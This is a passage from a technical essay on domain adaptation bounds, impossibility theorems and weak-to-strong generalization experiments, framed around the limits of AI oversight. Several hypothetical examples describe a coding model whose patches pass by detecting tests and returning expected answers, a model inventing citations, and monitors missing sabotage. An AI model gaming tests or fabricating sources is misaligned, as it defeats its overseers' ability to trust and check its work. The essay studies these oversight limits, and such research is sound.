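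For λ, start with the cut-off at 0, where the source error is 0 and the target error is 1. Moving the cut-off past a target point corrects one target error, and moving it past the next source point adds one source error. The two error rates always sum to 1 or to 1 − 1/N, so λ = 1 − 1/N. (The paper gives d as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ. These differ from the exact counts but lead to the same conclusion when ξ is small.)

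With 1,000 points in each domain, d is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. The model that labels everything 0 makes no errors on the source and mislabels every target point. The only other thresholds with no source error have cut-offs between 0 and ξ, and each gets one target point right. For the model that labels everything 0, the bound on target error is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which equals its actual target error.

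A reviewer of software patches could face a similar problem. For years, colleagues wrote the patches, and a tidy patch that passed its tests was nearly always sound. Now a coding model writes them, and some pass by detecting the tests and returning the expected answers. These look like the old patches in everything the reviewer checks, but the rule "tidy and passing means sound" is wrong for them.

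Whether the student amplifies the reviewer's errors here depends on what the reviewer can see. If neither the reviewer nor the student can tell the two kinds of patch apart, they fail together and there is no amplification. But if the reviewer reads the code closely and labels both kinds correctly, while the student can only represent thresholds, the student can copy the reviewer perfectly on the source and still be wrong on every target input. In the disagreement identity, D is 1 and ρ is 0. The earlier limit on how far a student can move from its supervisor does not prevent this, because it applies only when both belong to H, and the reviewer's rule is outside H.

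Adding the reviewer's rule to H lowers λ to 0 but raises d to 2, because that rule and the model that always answers 0 always agree on the source and always disagree on the target. The bound is still 1. Unlabelled data can now reveal the problem, although for large networks d is also high under many harmless shifts.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues consider three assumptions that people use to justify domain adaptation: covariate shift, a small d, and a small λ. The basic bound already implies that a small d and a small λ together are enough for success. The impossibility theorems show that the other two pairs, covariate shift with a small d and covariate shift with a small λ, are not enough.

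Both proofs use two possible worlds. For the interleaved points, the target labels are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point occurs in both domains and so no point has two labels. The learner receives the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both worlds. Each of its answers on a target point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target errors in the two worlds sum to 1. Therefore, for any learning method and any amount of data, the target error in at least one world is at least one half with probability at least one half. The result for a small d covers every class with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many inputs a class can label in all possible ways) when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

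For the reviewer's student, the coding model writes sound patches in one world and cheats in the other. Neither more graded patches from colleagues nor more ungraded patches from the coding model will show which world the student is in. Finding out requires someone to check some of the coding model's patches properly.

The covariate shift assumption adds so little because it only constrains inputs that occur in both domains. Requiring every target input to have some chance of occurring in the source doesn't help, because, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note, giving the missing points a tiny weight satisfies the requirement without changing the outcome. A learner would have to see the same inputs repeatedly to benefit, and long answers or patches almost never repeat exactly. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of examples needed grows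 without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under covariate shift, very strong assumptions about how the domains relate, and a target task that a small class can solve. It also shows that, in certain settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data.

### Reweighting can help or harm

Reweighting the source data to resemble the target uses information that ordinary training ignores, but it can help or hurt. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give one task in which it helps and another in which it hurts. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.85 and 0.95 are labeled 0, and the rest are labeled 1. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1.

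Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.85, which mislabels only the top 5% of the source. (A cut-off at 1 would mislabel 10%.) Reweighting concentrates on the source points above 0.95, which all have the label 1, and so moves the cut-off to 1. The target error then depends entirely on the target's labels:

| Training method | Target labels are all 1 | Target labels are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cut-off 0.85) | 100% | 0% |
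| Reweighted (cut-off 1) | 0% | 100% |

Both tasks have d = 1.9, and λ is 0.10 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the usual quantities barely distinguish them. As described, the second task violates the covariate shift assumption, because points above 0.95 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. The proof of the theorem fixes this by interleaving source and target points in that range, so that no point has two labels. A learner without target labels then cannot tell which row of the table to choose.

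For example, graders might approve short answers, reject long ones, and approve the few very long ones that cite their sources. A student limited to a simple rule about length learns to reject all long answers. The deployed model then starts to write only very long answers with citations. Reweighting gives the few graded answers like these more influence, so the student learns to approve them. This is an improvement if the new citations are real, but if the model invents them, the student approves every bad answer, all of which the length rule would have rejected.

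### Matching the features

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that matching source and target features can create a conditional shift where none existed. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 1½. A model that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, is correct on both domains, so λ is 0 for any model class that contains it.

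Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no test on the inputs can distinguish them. But the source has the label 1 in the upper half, and the target has it in the lower half. Whatever a model answers at a given point, it is wrong in exactly one domain, so

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

for every model h. Each reduction in source error raises the target error by the same amount. Matching the features lowered d from 2 to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1.

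Suppose a monitor checks the work of two AI models, and hedged language usually accompanies wrong answers from the older model but careful, correct answers from the newer one. If the monitor can tell which model wrote an answer, it can apply a different rule to each. If its designers remove all signs of authorship so that training on the older model will transfer, the monitor learns to treat hedging as a sign of error, and learning this more thoroughly makes it worse at judging the newer model.

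Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that uses matched features. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the label frequencies are at least as far apart as the features, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (distance between label frequencies − distance between features)²

The monitor from the earlier discussion of label shift is trained on transcripts half of which contain sabotage, then deployed where only 1% do. If its features match perfectly across the two domains, the bound implies that its error rates in training and deployment sum to at least 0.14. With two labels, counting gives a much stronger limit. Because the features match, the monitor flags the same share of transcripts in both domains. If it makes no errors in training, it flags half the transcripts in each domain, so it is wrong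 on at least 49% of them in deployment.

The lower bound is zero in the shifted-interval example because both domains have equal numbers of each label. Similar label frequencies therefore do not prove that matching is safe.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN, the feature-matching method mentioned earlier, on four pairs of datasets of photographed and handwritten digits. Accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to differing label frequencies. The result fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in other ways that could have caused the decline.

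*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extends the lower bound to more than two labels and proposes a remedy. The method estimates how much more or less common each label is in the target, reweights the source accordingly, and then matches the features. Across 100 tasks it improved on DANN by 6.55% on average, and it helped most where label frequencies differed most. The guarantee assumes that inputs with the same label have the same distribution of features in both domains. The shifted intervals violate this assumption, but the estimated label frequencies are equal and the features match, so the violation is not visible and the method changes nothing.

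### How common such shifts are

Conditional shift is common in at least one kind of real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tables of census and traffic records, mostly training models on one state or city and testing them on another. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, the paper reports conditional shift as the main cause in 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. These are shares of large drops in selected settings, so they don't measure how often shifts in general are conditional. In one comparison across time, from 2010 to 2017, conditional shift explained only 13% of the drop.

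Namkoong (2024), in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, explains how the method divides a performance drop between causes. It finds inputs that are plausible in both domains. On those inputs, it compares the model's error under the source's labels with its error under the target's, and counts the difference as conditional shift. It attributes the rest of the drop to changes in the mix of inputs.

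If this method could not separate odd from even multiples of ξ, it would attribute the whole failure on the interleaved points to conditional shift, even though no point changes its label. So the kind of shift depends partly on how finely the data describe the inputs. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain most of what they found. A model that used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. After they added a language variable, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico.

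*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden variables affecting both inputs and outcomes are common in tabular benchmarks. When such a variable changes, the inputs, the label frequencies and the correct label for a given input can all change together. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns the opposite trend.

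*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tasks and finds that target accuracy follows source accuracy fairly closely, with larger drops where label frequencies change more. Liu and colleagues, however, found that target accuracy stops following source accuracy under strong conditional shift. The two benchmarks may contain different mixtures of shifts, and label frequencies can change under conditional shift as well as under label shift.

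A few correct target labels can help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each record into features and tested 7,650 pairs of US states across three census tasks. For predicting public health insurance, fine-tuning a small network on 32 labelled target examples raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases.

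Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift to be rarer in images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what determines the label. That is plausible for naming the object in a photograph but less so for oversight, where the correct label may depend on whether a cited paper exists or what a program does when it runs. A transcript that omits those facts resembles a census table without the language variable. None of these studies measures how often this happens in oversight.

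### Worst cases and typical cases

The impossibility theorems show that there are cases where adaptation fails, but not how likely those cases are. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare tasks. They assume covariate shift and a known probability for each combination of source, target and correct labelling. They then measure a learner by its average target error over all these combinations. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data.

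Suppose the interleaved target points share their neighbours' label in 99 tasks out of 100. Always answering 0 then has an average error of 1%, although it gets every target point wrong in the hundredth task. If the two worlds are equally likely, no learner can get its average error below 50%. Dong and colleagues measure this difficulty by the uncertainty that remains about the target labels after the learner has seen all its data, which is about 0.08 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. They prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

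Some empirical evidence supports the objection. Namkoong reports that the worst-case distributions computed by one family of robust training methods do not resemble real target states. Training tree-based models on such a distribution improved accuracy in the worst state but sharply reduced overall accuracy across the states.

In oversight, the probabilities are hard to know. A coding model trained to get its patches accepted does not produce a random sample of the patches humans write, and training can make the rare patches that fool the reviewer common. A reviewer whose experience with human-written patches suggests that tidy patches which pass their tests are almost always sound may therefore trust the model's patches too much.

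## GPT-2-level models supervising GPT-4, with no shift

Students can amplify their supervisors' errors even without distribution shift, so the effect of a shift is easier to judge against a case without one. The best-known example comes from a 2023 OpenAI study, in which Burns and colleagues introduced the term weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people.

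For each language task, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" split a dataset in half. It fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct labels of one half, then used that model to label the other half. It fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, and a copy of the larger model on correct labels to set the ceiling for PGR. The training and test examples all came from the same dataset, so P, Q and T are the same distribution.

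The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, with compute that spanned seven orders of magnitude. GPT-2 itself was not among them, so "GPT-2-level" is a rough comparison. There were three kinds of task. For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into yes/no questions. The chess puzzles required the model to find the best move, and reward modelling required it to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred.

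| Task | PGR with the weakest supervisors | Higher PGRs | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | above 20% | often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 | above 40% when the models are close in size | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10% | almost never above 20% | little change |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination, so amplification was rare. Reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, had the weakest results. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised PGR on this task by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

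On chess puzzles, some large students fine-tuned on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. PGR does not show this negative transfer. The students had already learned more from the games in their pretraining data than they could learn from the labels.

Pretraining may also have inflated the language results, because the models had probably read similar questions and answers written by people. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had never seen a class label in pretraining. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised a classifier built on the features of a stronger model. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. This is a PGR of about 42%, so the effect does not depend on having seen the answers before.

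### How much the students copied

The students still copied many of their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen the whole dataset once. Memorising individual labels cannot explain the fall, because no example had been repeated. More likely, the student was learning systematic errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires correct labels. On the language tasks, using agreement with the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

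The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, both make the same mistake on at least 10% of inputs.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. In the disagreement identity, D grew with student size, most strongly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

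They reduced the copying further by changing the labels during training. In place of the supervisor's label w(x), the student trains towards

(1 − α) · w(x) + α · ŝ(x)

Here w(x) is the probability that the supervisor assigns to the label 1, and ŝ(x) is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If w(x) is 0.3 and ŝ(x) is 1, the training target at α = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which makes the student more confident in its own answer.

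With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. The method reinforces the student's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, so it depends on the student already being able to do the task. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. It also requires an estimate of the label frequencies, because the cut-off for rounding is set so that the right share of each batch counts as 1. That share was one half in these balanced datasets, but for a monitor meant to detect rare sabotage, it would have to be estimated from the supervisor's predictions.

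### Errors that are easy to copy

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on a set of science questions. One kind of supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce all of its errors, and the student barely improved on it. They then replaced its labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. When they added random flips to the first supervisor's labels, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

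One experiment with language models compared several sets of labels that had the same number of errors in different places, such as on the longest prompts or on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident. PGR varied widely across these sets. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than the errors of a real weak model.

In an extreme case, every prompt included the supervisor's label, presented as somebody's opinion and followed by "What do you think?" The student could copy its supervisor perfectly by repeating the opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

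A human supervisor may be closer to this extreme than a small language model is. Models pretrained on human writing can probably predict what people will say, mistakes included, better than GPT-4 could predict a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues list this among the reasons their results may be too optimistic.

### The misfit theorem

The bounds in the earlier sections add the student's disagreement to the supervisor's error. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which one can subtract it instead. Their theorem is about predicting numbers, and it measures error by the average squared difference. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor and s the student, with E the average over inputs from Q. Then

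E(s − f)² ≤ E(w − f)² − E(s − w)²

The last term, the misfit, measures how badly the student fits the labels it trained on. If the supervisor's error is 2 and the misfit is 0.5, the student's error is at most 1.5.

The theorem has three conditions. The class of possible students has to be convex, which means that averaging the outputs of any two students, in any proportion, gives another possible student. The truth has to be in the class, and training has to find the student that fits the supervisor best over the whole of Q. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a network gives a convex class.

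The proof is geometric. Think of each model as a point, with the root of the average squared difference between two models as their distance. The student s is the point of the class closest to w. Now move from s a small fraction t of the way towards f. Since the class is convex and contains f, the new point is also a possible student, so it cannot be closer to w than s is:

E(s + t(f − s) − w)² ≥ E(s − w)²

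Expanding the left side, cancelling, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves

E[(f − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

The triangle formed by w, s and f therefore has an angle of at least 90° at s. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the opposite side, from w to f, is at least the sum of the other two squared lengths, which is the theorem.

In the disagreement identity for two labels, a gain as large as D would require ρ = 1, meaning that the student departs from the supervisor only where the supervisor is wrong. The misfit theorem is a similarly strong guarantee, and it depends heavily on the condition that the truth is in the student's class. In one simulation, Charikar and colleagues broke this condition by giving the larger model too little pretraining data, so that it learned worse features than the smaller model. When the larger model then trained on the smaller one's labels, it did worse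 than the smaller one by about the amount of the misfit.

With finite data and a true function that is only close to the class, the theorem holds up to additional error terms, which matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained chemistry model on the labels of each of eight smaller models to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit (1.07 against 0.90 in the best case). The supervisor's error minus the misfit still identified the best of the eight students, although computing it requires the supervisor's true error.

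*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The misfit is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(s‖w), where s is the student and w is the supervisor. The student has to minimise this divergence, whereas ordinary training minimises KL(w‖s). Ordinary classifiers also do not form the convex class that the theorem requires, so the student becomes a weighted mixture of k classifiers, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. In experiments, a mixture of 100 was enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely. The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy, so a student can satisfy it and still give more wrong answers than its supervisor.

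*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the convexity condition by working with expected gain and expected misfit. In its analysis, a gain is more likely when the student comes close to the supervisor's posterior mean, roughly the prediction of an average supervisor. It gives a squared-loss example in which making the student larger is enough to achieve this.

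### The same guarantee under covariate shift

The theorem compares the student with its supervisor on the distribution the student was trained on. If the mix of inputs changes afterwards, the guarantee can fail even if all three conditions held in training.

Suppose a grader counts the mistakes in short reports (a) and long reports (b). No report contains a mistake, so the true count is always 0. The grader correctly counts 0 in every short report but wrongly counts 2 in every long one. The student cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it gives every report the same number. The class of these constant students is convex and contains the truth.

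In training, half of the reports are short. The constant that best fits the grader's labels is their average, 1. The grader's squared error is ½ · 0² + ½ · 2² = 2, and the student's error and the misfit are both 1. The theorem holds exactly, and the student's error is half the grader's.

In use, 90% of the reports are short. The grader's error falls to 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, while the student still answers 1 everywhere, so its error stays at 1. The student had half the grader's error in training but now has 2.5 times as much. The misfit in use is 1, so applying the theorem there would bound the student's error at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is impossible.

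This is a mild covariate shift. Both kinds of report appear in training, no correct label changes, and one student is right on both distributions, so λ is zero. The divergence d is also zero for this class, because two constants differ by the same amount on every input. The basic bound therefore correctly predicts that the student's error will not rise. The result is amplification without degradation. The student is no worse than before, but it could not benefit when the shift made the inputs that the grader gets right more common.

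The student amplifies the grader's errors only when fewer than a quarter of the reports in use are long. If the shift went the other way and 90% of the reports in use were long, the grader's error would be 3.6 and the student's would still be 1. Reweighting also works well in this example. If short reports count for 90% of the weight in training, the student answers 0.2 and has an error of 0.04 in use, a tenth of the grader's. But this requires knowing the mix of reports in use before training.

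A mismatch between the data a supervisor learned from and the inputs it labels can also affect how much the student gains. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses simple models of data in which one group of inputs is rarer than another. In these models, when the student's and supervisor's features have little in common, the student gains most if the rarer group makes up about the same share of both datasets.

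### Errors the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe more exactly which errors a student inherits. They consider squared loss and students that are linear in their training labels, such as a linear layer on fixed features. In the simplest case, training projects the labels onto the space of functions that the student can represent. The supervisor's error then has two parts. The student inherits the part inside this space in full and filters out the part outside it. If the truth itself has a part outside the space, of size A, then

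student's error = A + inherited part

gain over the supervisor = filtered part − A

The gain equals the misfit when A is zero. If A is larger than the filtered part, the student amplifies the supervisor's errors even without distribution shift.

The grader's error is 0 on short reports and 2 on long ones. This is the sum of a part the student inherits, (1, 1), and a part that is filtered out, (−1, 1). When short and long reports are equally common, the two parts are orthogonal and each contributes 1 to the squared error. The grader is right on short reports because the two parts cancel there. Filtering removed the −1 and left the student with an error of +1 on short reports, so the student does worse relative to the grader as the share of short reports in use grows.

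A supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor measure of its value to a student. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie outside the space the student can represent.

Unlabelled data cannot always reveal which supervisor helps. In Li and Cai's example, each input has three independent features u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use only u and z. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z. Supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v, and its student learns −2u + z. The truth is ½u + v in one world and the negative of this in the other. The squared errors are:

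| Model | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, the student amplifies the errors of supervisor 1 and corrects some of those of supervisor 2. In the second world, it is the other way round. The inputs, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are the same in both worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish one world from the other. The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation use the same kind of argument, but this example involves no shift.

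The gain is also a poor guide to which supervisor to use. In the first world, supervisor 1 produces the better student even though that student is worse than its supervisor. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in could train on the average of the two supervisors' labels, which gives an error of 2.25 in either world.

If we know that the student can represent the truth, we can use unlabelled data to find the gain from each supervisor, but not always the best way to combine the supervisors. We can then use correct labels to find good weights. With m supervisors, the number of labels needed depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has.

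### Why a student fails to copy its supervisor

Any gain over the supervisor needs something that prevents exact copying. Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has proposed several candidates.

Limiting the student's data may be enough to make it outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that are the same kind of linear model and train by the same rule until they fit their data. The student outperforms the supervisor only if the number of examples it gets from the supervisor is in an intermediate range. It learns too little about the task if it gets too few examples, and it inherits the supervisor's noise if it gets too many. Depending on the data, this range can split in two.

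*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained student language models on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens to match a smaller teacher's predictions. The students beat their teacher only when the data were limited. With enough tokens, their loss rose until it matched the teacher's.

Early stopping has a similar effect to limiting the data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a very wide network that learns from a narrower one with unlimited data. The student learns the main part of the task first and the supervisor's errors later. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the best possible student error is the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of 0.01. Without early stopping, the student reaches the supervisor's error.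 If the task has several components that the student learns at different speeds, no single stopping time is best for all of them, and the gain can be smaller.

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* learns to use clues that its supervisor cannot. Some images contain only an easy clue to the label, some only a hard one, and some both. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses on images that have only hard ones. But it labels images with both clues correctly, and the student can learn to use the hard clues from these. The proof requires images with both clues to be much more common than images with only hard ones. This student also loses its gain if it trains for too long.

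Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can also filter out the supervisor's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a linear supervisor and student that both use the standard ridge penalty. A student with a suitable penalty can outperform the supervisor if the supervisor's penalty was too weak, but no ridge penalty lets it do so if the supervisor's was at or above the best value. A student can outperform even a well-tuned supervisor if the student's penalty is stronger on some features than others in a way that suits the task, which good pretraining might provide.

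Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find a similar limit on how fast errors fall as data increase. The student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than an optimally tuned supervisor's. If the supervisor is badly tuned, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even when more data do not improve the supervisor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, attribute the gain to the student filtering out noise that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves in the supervisor.

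These explanations mostly concern supervisor errors that better training could have removed. Other errors occur because the supervisor lacks the features it would need. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows that the student copies such errors when its own main features cover what the supervisor's miss. Suppose a weak model that cannot recognise sarcasm labels sarcastic reviews as positive. A student can learn from these labels that sarcastic reviews count as positive only if it recognises sarcasm well. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors. One possible explanation is that Burns and colleagues' students saw too few examples to learn such rules.

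Xue and colleagues turn this overlap into a measure that can be computed without correct labels for the student's data. In tests on 150 small transformers and 52 language models, the measure correlated strongly with student performance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a simpler measure, the similarity between supervisor and student before training, on 12 pairs of models and 15 of Burns and colleagues' tasks. Li and Cai cite that paper as evidence that gains depend on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

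Such measures are compatible with Li and Cai's two worlds. Xue and colleagues assume that the supervisor learned from correct labels by a known method, and Li and Cai prove that this kind of knowledge reveals part of the truth. Nobody knows the corresponding method for human supervisors.

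## Supervisors labelling unfamiliar images, reviews and exam questions

In the GPT-4 experiments, each supervisor labelled the kind of data it had learned from. Jeon and colleagues instead trained a small model on one dataset with correct labels, used it to label examples from a second dataset, and trained a larger model on those labels. They tested the larger model on held-out examples from the second dataset. The shift is therefore between P and Q, and T is the same as Q.

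The first experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and frost. The supervisor was AlexNet, trained on clean photographs. The student was a classifier on the features of DINO ResNet50, a network pretrained without labels. PGR was 74% on clean photographs but negative on 11 of the 19 corruptions, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor on those 11.

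The count of 11 is based on averages over two versions of the experiment. With the standard AlexNet, PGR was negative on 6 corruptions. With AlexNets whose last layer the researchers had retrained from different random starts, it was negative on 14. Fog probably should not count among the 11, because its PGR in the second version is −2.75% even though the student's accuracy there (14.04%) is slightly above the supervisor's (13.92%).

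The amplification was also small. The student was never more than two percentage points less accurate than its supervisor on any corruption, partly because the supervisor's accuracy was already so low. Under impulse noise, the retrained AlexNets were right on 4.0% of photographs and their students on 3.4%. With correct labels, the same student reached 38%. The main effect of the shift was that the student gained almost nothing from its better features.

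### New cameras, hospitals, reviewers and exams

Jeon and colleagues next tested shifts that occur in practice. iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, with a shift to new camera locations. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides, some with tumours, from different hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images from different periods. AlexNet again supervised a classifier on DINO features, this time from a larger DINO model. For each dataset, they used 70% of the shifted data to train the student, 10% to choose settings and 20% for testing.

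Both text tasks used language models. In one, the models rated Amazon reviews by reviewers absent from the supervisor's training data. In the other, the supervisor trained on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, and labelled MedQA, a set of American ones.

| Data and student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61.0% |
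| iWildCam, shifted | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4.2% |
| Camelyon17, shifted | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2.5% |
| FMoW, shifted | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1.3% |
| Amazon, no shift, Llama 8B | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31.0% |
| Amazon, shifted, Llama 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 10.9% |
| Amazon, no shift, Qwen 7B | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Amazon, shifted, Qwen 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
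| Amazon, shifted, Qwen 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 49.7% |
| Exams, shifted, Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Exams, shifted, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 17.5% |

(The PGRs are averages over several runs, so they can differ a little from what the average accuracies imply.)

PGR was 61% on ImageNet and close to zero on the three shifted image datasets. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shift from differences between datasets, because the only unshifted image run was on ImageNet. The corrupted photographs are a cleaner test. Still, the student reached 95% on iWildCam with correct labels and 47% with AlexNet's, so AlexNet's labels clearly limited its performance.

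On the Amazon reviews, which allow a comparison within one dataset, the shift mattered less than PGR suggests. For Llama, PGR fell from 31% to 11%, but the student's lead over its supervisor hardly changed (0.49 points without the shift, 0.43 with it). For Qwen 7B, PGR fell even though the lead grew from 0.90 to 1.35 points. PGR fell because it divides the lead by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which more than doubled, from 1.6 to 4.0 points for Llama and from 1.7 to 4.4 for Qwen. The supervisors lost about 1.5 points to the shift, and the ceilings rose by about 1, perhaps because the shifted runs had more training data.

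The exam results provide little evidence about the effect of shift, because there was no unshifted run to compare them with and the supervisor's score of 25.7% is about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

### Preferences that changed with little effect

One result seems to contradict the rest. Jeon and colleagues trained small reward models on people's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful. They used these models to label which answers were more harmless, then trained a larger chatbot on those labels. This is partly a conditional shift, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful. They scored the chatbot by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred its answer. PGR was 21.8%, slightly below the 23.3% reached when the supervisors had learned from harmlessness judgements.

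This is weak evidence that the shift was harmless. The shifted run had three times as much fine-tuning data, which could have hidden any harm from the shift. The supervisor's win rate is also 59.82% in both runs, although the two supervisors learned from different judgements. Either the shift did not lower the supervisor's win rate, or both runs used the same measurement. Either way, the comparison does not show what happens to a student when a shift makes its supervisor worse.

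### Which terms grew

With T equal to Q, the chained bound has no terms for a shift after training:

ε_Q(s) ≤ ε_P(w) + ε_Q(s,w) + ½ d(P,Q) + λ_PQ

The terms on the right other than ε_Q(s,w) bound the supervisor's error on the new data. For the standard AlexNet, that error rose from 44% on clean photographs to between 54% and 96% on corrupted ones, depending on the corruption. But the study gives neither d nor λ, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase the theory would attribute to each.

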